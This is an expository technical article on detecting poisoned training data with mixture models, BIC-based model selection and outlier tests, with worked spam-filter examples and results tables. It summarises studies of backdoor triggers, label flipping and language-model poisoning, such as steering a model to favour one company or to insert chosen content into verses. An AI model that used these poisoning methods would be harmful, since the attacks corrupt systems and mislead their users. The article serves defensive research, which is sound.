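# Detecting Data Poisoning in Training Sets with Mixture Models and Outlier Tests

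## Data poisoning as a statistical problem

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and a language model learns from trillions of words, most of them written by strangers. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds harmful examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. This requires no access to the model or to the computers that train it.

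The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted the training of a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Cases outside the laboratory are rarer. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Both systems kept learning from messages sent by the public.

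One defence is to search the training set for examples that do not belong and remove them before training, which security researchers call data sanitization. It is hard to define "do not belong" when an adversary chose the examples.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make the model useless, which NIST calls availability poisoning. NIST cites an early case in which Nelson and colleagues built spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail. Label flipping is a cruder method with the same aim, in which the attacker adds ordinary examples under the wrong label.

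Some attackers want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned pictures with the patch to that class. In targeted poisoning, a related attack, the attacker uses no trigger and wants the model to get a few particular inputs wrong.

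Attackers may also want to steer the answers a language model gives its users. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections as a route for doing this. They trained small language models on web text that included a very small share of snippets favouring one company over a rival (Boeing and Airbus were one pair), and the trained models gave higher probability to sentences favouring the same company. Steering can also be tied to a particular task. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models whose fine-tuning data had taught them to include content chosen by an attacker, such as the name of an animal, in every short verse they wrote. The request for a verse triggers this behaviour, so the attack needs no special trigger word.

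The attacker's aim determines what evidence, besides the training data, might reveal the attack. NIST points out that availability poisoning shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoored model scores normally on ordinary test data, and a model poisoned to favor one aircraft maker over another probably does too, so the training data may be the best place to look for these attacks.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates dirty-label poison, in which the attacker changes the labels, from clean-label poison, in which the labels stay correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which Wan and colleagues used both kinds to tie Joe Biden to positive sentiment. In the clean-label version, a sentence such as "I like Joe Biden" had to have the label a human would give it. Manual review does little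 to catch the subtler kinds of poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples whose content an attacker had slightly altered without changing the label.

### The contamination model

Statisticians had a description of this situation long before anyone attacked a spam filter. In 1964 Huber proposed that a data set with some bad entries comes from the distribution

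(1 − ε)P + εQ

Honest examples come from the clean distribution P, and the attacker's examples come from the poison distribution Q. The poison rate ε is the share of training examples that the attacker inserted or altered. In the mixture model, each training example comes independently from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. Sun and colleagues' most heavily poisoned setting had 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones, so ε was 50/1,050, or 4.8%. Some papers divide by the number of clean examples instead, which makes little difference when ε is small. A far smaller ε can still matter in web-scale data, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

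Huber's Q is fixed in advance, but a real attacker may look at the clean data before deciding what to add. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) equates this adaptive version with what security researchers call data poisoning, and proves that it is equivalent to Huber's. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes a stronger adversary that can also change or delete honest examples. The formula fits this case less well because, if the attacker picks which examples to overwrite, the remaining ones are no longer a fair sample from P.

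The formula puts no restriction on Q. A defender sees only the mixture, which can be split into P and Q in many ways. For example, ε could be zero and P could simply be an unusual distribution. NIST reports a similar point about backdoors from Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about how Q differs from P, and no detector can work where the two are identical.

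Defenders vary widely in how much they know besides the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Many published defences start from a reference set of examples verified as clean. Han and colleagues list sizes from 100 examples to 10,000 images, and report that one such detector did worse than a random baseline when its 100 references included a single poisoned image. Their own method uses a small verified set of both clean and poisoned examples.

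*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder case of embedded poisoning, in which an unknown subset of the only available data is poisoned. The defender does not know whether an attack has happened, how many examples are poisoned, or which class they are in. The defender therefore cannot tune a detector on trusted data, and any average or typical distance the detector relies on comes from data the attacker has already tampered with.

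### Two bets

Most detectors for the embedded case rest on one of two bets about Q.

Outlier tests assume that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) give the reasoning for this assumption in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Poison that looks just like the clean data should barely change what the model learns, so an attacker who wants an effect has to put the poison somewhere unusual. The defender therefore gives each example an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is compared with the rest, and discards the examples with the highest scores.

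Grouping methods assume that poisoned examples resemble one another. A handful of examples can change a model trained on a huge clean set only if they all push it in the same direction. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) base their filter in *TraceGuard* on this argument, reasoning that poisoned examples that share a trigger or a repeated false association leave a pattern across the data set, even when each looks plausible alone. The defender looks for these groups by clustering or by fitting a mixture model, which represents the data's distribution as a weighted sum of simpler distributions called components.

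Suppose an attacker adds 300 nearly identical booking confirmations from one airline to a spam filter's training set, all labelled "spam". A common outlier test scores each email by its distance from its nearest neighbours with the same label. Each confirmation has 299 near-copies, so it scores lower than most real spam, which is more varied. If the defender discards the few per cent of emails with the highest scores, some unusual but genuine spam is lost and the confirmations stay. Koh and colleagues point out that a tight cluster passes a nearest-neighbour test however far it lies from everything else.

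The defender can then fit a mixture model to the spam class, using an algorithm called EM to fit the components and a criterion called BIC to choose how many there should be. One component will probably contain the confirmations, with their own vocabulary of gates and departure times, because the coordination that got them past the outlier test also makes them cluster. The cluster alone doesn't prove poisoning, since real spam campaigns form clusters too. But these emails fit the model of ordinary mail much better than they fit the rest of the spam, and the defender can remove all 300 together on that evidence.

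Li, Miller and colleagues ran a messier version of this comparison. They started with about 17,500 real emails and added between 1,000 and 6,000 ordinary ones labelled as spam. They tested their mixture method against a neighbour test, which compares each email's label with the labels of the ten most similar emails. With 1,000 poisoned emails, the mixture method found 89% of them and the neighbour test found 84%. With 6,000, the mixture method still found 89%, but the neighbour test found only 58%, as one would expect when many of a poisoned email's neighbours are also poisoned.

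This result comes from a test with 6,000 poisoned emails, a poison rate of about 26%, which is far more than most attackers could manage. When the experimenters poisoned both classes at once, the neighbour test found about as much poison as the mixture method, and slightly more in most of those trials. The mixture method also assumes that poisoned examples form a group, so it can fail, for instance, when they have little in common or when a legitimate minority of the data forms a small, unusual group.

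### Keeping score

Three rates describe what a detector flags:

- True positive rate (TPR), also called recall = poisoned examples flagged ÷ all poisoned examples
- False positive rate (FPR) = clean examples flagged ÷ all clean examples
- Precision = poisoned examples flagged ÷ all examples flagged

In the 6,000-email attack, the neighbour test had a TPR of 58% and an FPR of 21%. Since clean emails outnumbered poisoned ones by almost three to one, slightly more than half of the emails it flagged were clean. The mixture method had an FPR of 6.5% and a precision of about 82%.

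Precision depends on the poison rate as well as on the detector:

precision = ε·TPR ÷ (ε·TPR + (1 − ε)·FPR)

This makes rare poison hard to deal with. Averaged over 19 attack set-ups, the filter of Li, Xiao and colleagues removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In a set of a million examples of which 1,000 are poisoned, a filter with those rates would catch 984 poisoned examples but also flag nearly 54,000 clean ones, for a precision under 2%. Someone training on scraped web data may not mind losing a twentieth of it, but a hospital with a small set of scans would mind very much, and so would an investigator who has to read every flagged example.

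None of these rates measures whether the attack still works, so researchers train a model on the remaining data and calculate the attack success rate, which is how often the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. For a backdoored classifier, this is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Sun and colleagues define it for their language models as the share of responses on the target task that contain the planted content. If the attacker only wanted to lower accuracy, researchers use test accuracy instead.

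*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. The attacker in the study added a faint clap to about 5,400 recordings of assorted words and relabelled them "left". The researchers then filtered the data in several ways and trained a new classifier each time. They measured accuracy on a test set in which one class in twelve carries the clap.

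| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 86.9% |
| Random 30% of the data | 29.8% | 30.0% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| Spectral signatures, an outlier method | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% | 70.8% |
| Clustering of learned representations | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% | 93.6% |
| Perfect filter, for comparison | 100% | 0% | 0.3% | 94.9% |

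The outlier method removed seven in ten of the poisoned recordings but had no effect on the backdoor, because the remaining 1,600 or so were enough to make it work. It also removed so much clean data that the classifier became much less accurate, so the defender would have been better off not filtering. Clustering left about two dozen poisoned recordings, and the backdoor almost disappeared. TPR, the share of poisoned recordings removed, is an imperfect guide to attack success even when it is near 100%. Two variants of the clustering filter each removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings, but the attack success rates afterwards were 0.3% and 5.2%.

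The spam experiment supports the same conclusion. Six thousand mislabelled emails cut the test accuracy of a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, from 95% to 75%. The neighbour test removed 58% of those emails, but also a fifth of the clean mail, and accuracy rose only to 78%. With the mixture method instead, accuracy rose to 93%.

Han and colleagues require a defence to make the attack fail, keep accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, and waste few examples. Discarding most of the training set meets the first requirement but fails the other two. The defender therefore has to decide how much to remove, and in the embedded case has to do so without knowing ε.

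## Fitting a mixture model and choosing the number of components

A defender who expects poisoned examples to form a group needs a way to fit several distributions to the same data and a rule for deciding from the data how many to use. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) combines the two in a spam filter simple enough to work through in full.

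Their starting point is a naive Bayes filter. It ignores word order and represents an email x as a list of counts, where x(w) is the number of times word w occurs. Each class has one word distribution, λ, which gives every word in the dictionary a probability based on how often it occurs in that class's training emails. The probability of an email is the product of the probabilities of its words:

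P(x | spam) = ∏ λ(w)^x(w)

The filter does the same calculation for legitimate mail, which spam researchers call ham. It then adjusts for how common each class is and picks the class with the higher probability.

Because a single distribution describes all spam, every email labelled "spam" shifts it. An attacker can exploit this by sending ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address, so that they enter the training set as spam. With enough of them, the spam distribution comes to resemble the ham distribution, and the filter can no longer separate the two.

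Miller and colleagues gave spam a second word distribution to absorb the attack:

P(x | spam) = β₁ ∏ λ₁(w)^x(w) + β₂ ∏ λ₂(w)^x(w)

The mixing weights β₁ and β₂ add up to one and give the share of spam-labelled emails that come from each component. This is the contamination model applied to the spam class, with β₂ as the poison rate within that class, except that the poison distribution Q is now restricted to what a single word distribution can describe.

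### Fitting the two components with EM

If the defender knew which component each email came from, they could estimate λ₁ and λ₂ just by counting. Knowing λ₁ and λ₂ would in turn make it easy to work out each email's probable component. The EM algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

The E-step computes, for each email, the probability that it came from component j:

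r_j(x) = β_j ∏ λ_j(w)^x(w) ÷ [β₁ ∏ λ₁(w)^x(w) + β₂ ∏ λ₂(w)^x(w)]

The M-step re-estimates the model, counting each email towards each component in proportion to r_j(x). Here N(x) is the number of words in email x, and the sums run over all spam-labelled emails:

β_j = average of r_j(x)

λ_j(w) = Σ r_j(x)·x(w) ÷ Σ r_j(x)·N(x)

Miller and colleagues also add a millionth to every word's count, because a word with probability zero would give any email containing it a probability of zero.

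With text, the E-step usually assigns each document almost entirely to one component. Suppose the words of a 100-word email are, on average, 10% more probable under component 2 than under component 1. The whole email is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as probable under component 2, so r₂(x) is close to one unless β₂ is tiny.

Each round of EM increases the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training data. The algorithm stops when the increases become negligible. Its solution may be better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting guess. Miller and colleagues chose theirs to steer the attack samples into component 2.

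The starting values for EM depend on whether the defender already has a clean filter. In the retraining case, the defender has one and receives a new batch of spam-labelled emails that may contain poison. Component 1 starts from the word frequencies of the old spam, and component 2 starts from those of the new batch, with each email weighted by the old filter's probability that it is ham. In the embedded case, there is no clean filter, so component 1 starts from all the spam-labelled emails, poison included, and component 2 starts from the ham training set. Both mixing weights start at one half. Component 1 is contaminated at first, but EM can correct this by moving the attack emails to component 2.

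After fitting, the defender compares each component with the ham model. If the ham model explains a large percentage of a component's emails better than the component does, the defender discards that component and uses the other component as the spam model. Miller and colleagues do not say how large the percentage must be. The rule depends on the ham being clean, and they leave attacks that poison both classes to future work.

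### The Bayesian information criterion

Two components always fit the training data at least as well as one, because the second can simply copy the first. The log-likelihood alone therefore cannot show whether a second component is needed. BIC adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ½ log n − log-likelihood

Here n is the number of training examples, and the logarithms are natural. Miller and colleagues fit both models and use the two-component defence only if the two-component model has the lower BIC.

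Li and colleagues, whose 2022 defence builds on the same idea, explain BIC as the length of a message in two parts. The first part describes the model's parameters, and the second describes the data using a code based on the model. With natural logarithms, an outcome with probability p takes −log p nats to describe, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that fits well therefore makes the second part short. The ½ log n comes from the precision used to describe each parameter. A sample of n examples typically determines a parameter to within about 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes about log √n, or ½ log n, nats. A second component is worth adding if it shortens the description of the emails by more than the length needed to describe its parameters.

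### The spam experiment

Miller and colleagues trained on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam emails from the public TREC 2005 corpus and tested on about 4,000 others. They reduced words to their stems and dropped very common ones, leaving a dictionary of 19,080 words. To make an attack email, they copied the length of a randomly chosen spam email and drew each word independently from the ham distribution. A stronger attack used only the 8,645 words that are more common in ham than in spam. They added up to 100,000 attack emails to the spam class.

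In the retraining case, the ordinary filter's accuracy dropped rapidly beyond 20,000 attack emails, while the mixture filter's stayed around 90% throughout. The stronger attack hurt the ordinary filter sooner, but the mixture filter still performed well. No more than one attack email ended up in the true spam component at any attack size. The two-component model had the lower BIC for every attack tested.

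They tested the embedded case with only the first attack, because the stronger one requires a clean spam distribution, which nobody has in that situation. The mixture filter was about as accurate as the ordinary one against small attacks and far more accurate against large ones.

These tests favour the defence. The attack emails were random draws from the ham distribution, and in the embedded case component 2 started from that same distribution, so EM began with almost the right answer. Real ham is more varied, so a single distribution over words would describe it less well. The attacks were also very large, with 20,000 attack emails making up more than half of the training mail.

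### How small an attack can justify a component

BIC penalizes each parameter by ½ log n. A second component adds 19,079 free word probabilities (the last one follows, because they sum to one) and one mixing weight, for a total of 19,080 parameters. In a smaller attack, where 1,000 attack emails join the 7,977 spam emails, n is 8,977 and ½ log n is 4.55. The penalty for the second component is therefore 19,080 × 4.55, or about 87,000 nats. If the attack emails provide all of the improvement in fit, each must provide about 87 nats on average to offset the penalty.

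In an email of 100 words, that is 0.87 nats per word. The words must be, on average, 2.4 times as probable under the new component as under the single spam distribution. The requirement changes quickly with the size of the attack:

| Attack emails | Cost of second component (nats) | Gain needed per attack email (nats) | Average ratio of word probabilities, 100-word email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85,800 | 858 | 5,300 |
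| 300 | 86,100 | 287 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 86,800 | 87 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 93,500 | 9.3 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 110,600 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

Li and colleagues report average log-likelihoods between −850 and −880 for a group of emails from the same corpus. An email's fit can't improve by more than its whole description length, so 100 attack emails of that size would have almost no chance of justifying a component, because the component would have to predict their contents nearly perfectly.

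Repetition makes an attack easier to find. If the 300 near-identical airline confirmations from the earlier example each consist of the same 100 different words, a component devoted to them gives each word a probability of 1/100. If the single spam distribution gives these words a typical probability of 1/5,000, the gain is 3.9 nats per word, or about 390 per email, which is more than the 287 needed. For 300 varied, ordinary ham emails, the gain would probably be well below 287 nats per email.

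When an attack falls below the threshold, the filter keeps a single spam distribution with the poison still in it. This may do little harm to naive Bayes. Miller and colleagues report that BIC favoured two components whenever an attack reduced accuracy even slightly. But they also suggest using the mixture to clean data for other classifiers, which can be more sensitive. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, just 1,000 poisoned emails reduced a support vector machine's accuracy by more than six percentage points.

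The calculation assumes that the second component improves the fit only for the attack emails. Real spam is varied too, so a second component might lower the BIC even without an attack, for example by separating drug adverts from loan offers. During an attack, the model might still split the emails this way and leave the poison mixed in with real spam.

### Sharing parameters between components

Much of the 87,000 nats comes from parameters for words that have little to do with the attack. The second component has its own probability for every word in the dictionary, including words that are equally common in all kinds of mail and words that never occur in the attack emails.

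Graham and Miller (2006), in *Unsupervised learning of parsimonious mixtures on large spaces*, noted that BIC may "grossly underestimate the order" (the number of components) when there are very many features. They argued that the main problem is the models, because a standard mixture can only be simplified by removing a whole component. In their parsimonious mixtures, each component has its own probabilities for a subset of informative words and uses a shared distribution for the rest.

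*Parsimonious Topic Models with Salient Word Discovery* (Soleimani and Miller, 2014) applies the idea to topic models, which resemble mixtures except that one document can draw on several components, called topics. For each word and topic, an on/off switch determines whether the topic has its own probability for that word. The fitting algorithm flips the switches one at a time, keeps a change if it lowers BIC, and alternates this search with EM.

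They also changed the penalty, because standard BIC uses the same n for every parameter. A topic-specific word probability depends only on documents that contain the topic, so its penalty is ½ log(L/2π), where L is the total number of words in those documents. Another term adds the length of the code that records which switches are on. In three text collections, the average topic had its own probabilities for only about 3% to 7% of the words in the dictionary.

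Applying these figures to the spam filter gives a much lower threshold. Suppose that 5% of the dictionary, or 954 words, is specific to the attack component, and that the 1,000 attack emails have 100 words each:

- L is 100,000, so each specific word costs 4.8 nats, and all 954 cost about 4,600.
- Describing which 954 of the 19,080 words are specific costs about 3,800 nats.
- The component therefore costs about 8,400 nats, or 8.4 per attack email instead of 87.

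The result is about 5 nats per email if 3% of the words are specific to the component and 11 if 7% are. For an attack of 100 emails, a model with 5% specific words needs a gain in fit of 73 nats per email instead of 858, which a distinctive group could plausibly provide. The gain is also smaller because the component no longer adapts to the shared words, but separate probabilities for those words did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

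Continuous data raises the same problem. In a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions), the number of parameters per component grows with the square of the number of features if the component allows for correlations between all of them. A representation of 512 numbers requires about 132,000 parameters per component. Li and colleagues treated the features as independent within each component when they fitted mixtures to such representations, which reduces the number to about 1,000. This simplification can cause the opposite error. *Joint Parsimonious Modeling and Model Order Selection* warns that mixtures with independent features may end up with too many components, because extra ones make up for the correlations the model leaves out.

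Miller and colleagues suggested parsimonious mixtures for future work but warned that they would require extra computation. In *A Scalable Mixture Model Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2020) moved to mixtures that could describe several kinds of clean data as well as the attack. The 2022 version used parsimonious mixtures for text, and BIC then chose 21 components for ham and 18 for spam on clean TREC emails.

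With so many components, their number is a weak indicator of whether an attack has taken place. When the experimenters added between 1,000 and 5,000 ham emails to the spam class, BIC chose between 16 and 20 spam components, about as many as before. The number jumped to 31 only when they added 6,000. The number of ham components varied between 19 and 29 in the same runs, although they had not changed the ham. A defender with a parsimonious mixture therefore needs to test the individual components for poison. The 2022 defence does this by checking whether removing or revising each component lowers the total BIC.

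### AIC and the integrated completed likelihood

Sharing parameters is one way to lower the threshold, and a smaller penalty is another. The Akaike information criterion, AIC, has a penalty of one nat per parameter whatever the sample size:

AIC = (number of parameters) − log-likelihood

In the example with 1,000 attack emails, the AIC penalty for the standard second component would be 19,080 nats, or 19 per attack email instead of 87. However, Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018) point out in *Model Selection for Mixture Models* that AIC often selects too many components.

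Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, measured how often AIC and BIC choose too few or too many components on simulated data. In one test, they drew 200 data sets from a mixture of two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and allowed up to three components. With 100 observations per data set, BIC missed the second component half the time. AIC missed it only 7% of the time but chose a third component in 30% of the data sets. With 10,000 observations, BIC was right every time, while AIC still chose three components in 11.5% of the data sets. A search for poisoned data that relies on AIC is therefore more prone to false alarms, while one that relies on BIC is more likely to miss an attack when the data set is small.

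The integrated completed likelihood, ICL, adds a second penalty to BIC, for uncertainty about which component each example belongs to:

ICL = BIC − Σ r_j(x) log r_j(x)

The sum runs over all examples and components. The added term is close to zero when every example clearly belongs to one component, and it grows when components overlap. Celeux and colleagues recommend ICL mainly for clustering, where BIC tends to choose too many components on real data. However, they say the extra penalty is often too small to prevent ICL from doing the same.

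ICL would probably make little difference to the spam filter. The r_j(x) for a long email are nearly always close to zero or one, so the extra penalty almost vanishes. The penalty matters more for data with few features, where it could work against the defender. Poison that overlaps with clean data produces the uncertainty that ICL penalises, so ICL is more likely than BIC to merge the two.

### Where the theory behind BIC breaks down

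The usual derivation of BIC assumes a regular model, in which different parameter values always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, is invertible. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) lists mixtures among the many common models that don't meet these conditions.

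In the spam filter example, suppose there is no attack and a single word distribution describes spam correctly. The two-component model reproduces that distribution if β₂ is zero, whatever the value of λ₂, or if λ₂ equals λ₁, whatever the value of β₂. The data therefore cannot determine the parameters, so the assumptions fail for the larger model exactly when there is no poison.

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the parameter values a model allows. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, compared BIC's penalty with the one implied by the marginal likelihood in a small simulation. They fitted a mixture of two Gaussians with known variance, which has three parameters, so the BIC penalty is 1.5 log n. When the data came from two Gaussians, the marginal likelihood implied a penalty of 1.49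 log n. When the data came from one, it implied a penalty of only about 0.81 log n, close to the theoretical value of 0.75 log n. BIC's penalty is therefore about twice as large as it should be when the second component is redundant, which biases BIC towards too few components.

The correct penalty depends on the true distribution, which the analyst is trying to find out. Drton and Plummer propose a "singular BIC" that averages over the possibilities, but Nguyen and Nguyen cite a warning that it is hard to implement faithfully.

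BIC still has some theoretical support for mixtures. A criterion is consistent if the probability that it picks the true number of components approaches one as the sample grows. Keribin proved in 2000 that BIC is consistent for mixtures with a known maximum number of components, under demanding conditions that include component densities with up to five derivatives. Nguyen and Nguyen prove consistency under much weaker conditions, which require no derivatives, for penalties slightly larger than BIC's. One version replaces log n with (log n)^1.02, which makes the penalty about 5% larger for a sample of 100,000. In practice, this version nearly always picks the same number of components as BIC.

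Consistency helps a defender only if the amount of poison grows with the data set. Suppose m attack emails each improve the fit by g nats. The total gain is m × g, while the penalty grows with log n. If the poison rate stays fixed, m grows in proportion to n, and the gain eventually exceeds the penalty. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred examples, as some backdoor attackers do, can keep m fixed as the data set grows. The gain then stays about the same while the penalty slowly rises, so collecting more clean data makes the attack harder to find.

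For a simple family of Gaussian mixtures, Nguyen and Nguyen prove that as the sample grows, the worst-case error of any consistent criterion in estimating the distribution becomes arbitrarily many times larger than AIC's. This happens because a criterion can exclude spurious components only by also leaving out real ones that improve the fit by less than the penalty. A small group of poisoned examples, or one that closely resembles clean data, may be such a component.

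All of these consistency results assume that the data come from a mixture of the chosen kind. Emails do not, because people do not choose each word independently of the others. Nguyen and Nguyen show that BIC and AIC then eventually select a number of components that fits as well as any other candidate, but not necessarily the smallest such number. Celeux and colleagues observe that on real data BIC often selects a large number, sometimes the largest one considered. An extra component may therefore contain only ordinary mail that the existing components describe badly.

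## Removing poisoned components and samples by minimising BIC

The two-component spam filter depends on clean ham, so it may fail if an attacker also adds spam to the ham class. *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, by Li, Miller and colleagues (published in full in 2024), addresses this harder case. Their defence fits a mixture to every class and checks each class against the others. It works with any number of classes and needs no data known to be clean.

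A legitimate email labelled "spam" probably fits some component of the ham mixture better than any spam component, so moving it there improves the fit. If a whole spam component consists of such emails, removing that component saves parameters. Both changes lower BIC, so the defence searches for poison by testing which changes lower BIC.

### The search

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a mixture to each class with EM, and let BIC choose the number of components.
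2. Assign each example entirely to whichever component of its labelled class gives it the highest probability.
3. For each component of each class, calculate how much the total BIC would change after revising or removing that component.
4. Make the single change that lowers BIC the most, and re-estimate the components it affects.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no change lowers BIC.
6. Discard every example that has ended up in a class other than its label.

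The quantity to minimise is the complete-data BIC:

complete-data BIC = ½ log T × (number of parameters) − Σ log P(x | component of x)

T is the number of training examples across all classes, and the sum runs over all of them. "Complete data" means that the formula treats each example's component as known, whereas the ordinary likelihood averages over components. The formula also leaves out the mixing weights, which Li and colleagues say have little effect on detection. One or two extra bits per component record whether the component is poisoned and what to do with it.

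In step 3 there are three options for a component:

- **Keep it.** BIC does not change.
- **Revise it.** Examples that a component of another class explains best move to that component. The rest stay, and the algorithm re-estimates the component from them. The number of parameters is the same, so any reduction in BIC has to come from a better fit.
- **Remove it.** Every example moves to the best of the remaining components, in its own class or another. This saves ½ log T for each of the component's parameters but usually worsens the fit.

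Removing a component can greatly reduce the BIC penalty for model complexity. In the experiments on images of handwritten digits, each component had a mean and a variance for each of 784 pixels, or 1,568 parameters. With 14,000 training images, removing one component reduces the penalty by about 7,500 nats.

Revision reduces a problem with the two-component filter, where separating out a small attack could not improve the fit enough to outweigh the BIC penalty for a new component. Here the ham components already exist, so even a single mislabelled email in a mostly genuine spam component can move to one of them without adding parameters.

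The best choice for one component depends on the choices for all the others, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. The algorithm therefore makes one change at a time and may stop at a solution that is not the best overall. It can revise a component repeatedly and move an example back to a class it left, but it never restores a component it has removed.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains ten emails, each with a single score, such as the number of words about money. The four ham emails score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The six emails labelled spam score 0, 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Of these six, an attacker supplied the two that score 0 and 1, and the one that scores 3 is genuine but unusual spam.

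Let each component be a Gaussian with a variance of one, so that its mean is its only parameter. An email's misfit is then half its squared distance from the mean, plus a constant that can be ignored. Fitting gives ham one component with a mean of 0.5. Spam gets two: a low one containing 0, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1.33, and a high one containing 7, 8 and 9, with a mean of 8.

With ten emails, each parameter costs ½ log 10, or 1.15 nats. The three means cost 3.45 and the total misfit is 3.83, so BIC starts at 7.29. These are the possible changes in the first round:

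| Component | Emails | Change in BIC if revised | Change in BIC if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.43 | −0.56 |
| Low spam | 0, 1, 3 | −1.23 | −0.56 |
| High spam | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | +32.18 |

Revising the low spam component lowers BIC the most. Its sample with value 0 is closer to the ham mean of 0.5 than to the low spam mean of 1.33, so it moves to the ham component. The sample with value 1 is slightly closer to 1.33, so it stays for now. After re-estimation, the ham mean is 0.4 and the low spam mean is 2.

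In the second round, the spam-labelled 1 is closer to the ham mean, so it moves too, and BIC falls by another 0.85. Only the 3 is left in the low spam component. Merging it with ham would reduce the complexity penalty by 1.15 nats but worsen the fit by 2.68, so the search stops with BIC at 5.20. The defence discards the two emails whose label and final class differ, which are the two poisoned ones. It keeps the unusual 3, which a nearest-neighbour outlier test would rank as the most suspicious spam.

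The table also shows a weakness in the method, since removing the ham component lowers BIC by exactly as much as removing the low spam component. Both changes put the same seven emails into one component, and the formula has no term for that component's class.

This didn't matter here, because revision was better than either removal. But if the unusual spam email had scored 2 instead of 3, the best first move would have been to merge the two groups, lowering BIC by 0.94 whichever class kept the merged component. If ham kept it, the defence would discard three spam-labelled emails, two of them poisoned. If spam kept it, the defence would discard all four clean ham emails and leave the poison in place.

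Real data will usually break the tie. Poisoned emails tend to be scarcer than the clean emails they resemble, so the spam mixture describes them with a few coarse components, while the ham mixture fits its own emails closely. Moving the poisoned emails to the ham mixture therefore lowers BIC more than moving the clean emails to the spam mixture would. This difference probably shrinks as the number of poisoned emails grows.

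The 2020 version of the defence performs poorly when the wrong class serves as the reference. Li and colleagues designed it for defenders who know that one class is clean. They later tested it without that knowledge by applying it to ham and spam alternately. They started with ham, so the first step checked clean ham against poisoned spam. With 4,000 ham emails added to the spam class, the defence found 36% of the poison and discarded 32% of the clean mail. With 6,000, it found 11% and discarded 39%. In the second case, a support vector machine trained on the remaining emails was only 57% accurate, compared with 75% without any filtering. The newer defence reduces this risk by comparing the components of all classes before each change.

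### Results on text and images

Li and colleagues tested the defence on the TREC 2005 spam emails and on five classes from each of four other collections: 20 Newsgroups (posts to online discussion groups), MNIST (handwritten digits), and CIFAR10 and STL10 (small colour photographs). Their attacks gave random wrong labels to examples from one to five classes. The poison rate in the strongest attack was 21% for 20 Newsgroups, 29% for MNIST and 17% for the two photograph collections.

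They used parsimonious mixtures for the newsgroup posts, as they had for the emails, and Gaussian mixtures for the images. They fitted the Gaussian mixtures to the raw pixels for MNIST and, for the photographs, to a representation taken from the neural network that the attack targeted.

The next table gives test accuracy after the strongest attack on each collection. For TREC, that attack used 6,000 ham emails labelled as spam. The classifier was a support vector machine for the first three collections and a ResNet, a common type of image network, for the photographs. "Gradient SVD" is a method that looks for training examples with an unusual effect on the classifier.

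| Data | No attack | No defence | BIC mixture | Nearest neighbours | Gradient shaping | Gradient SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2005 | 95.2% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 77.5% | 63.1% | not run |
| 20 Newsgroups | 91.7% | 52.8% | 87.4% | 73.9% | 76.5% | 66.0% |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 62.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.3% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 78.1% |
| STL10 | 90.3% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 70.7% | 84.1% | 81.1% |

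The BIC mixture recovered between 82% and 95% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. It did less well when the attacker poisoned both classes of email. With 4,000 spam emails in the ham class and 2,000 ham emails in the spam class, accuracy rose from 71% to 87%.

The detection rates vary more than the accuracies:

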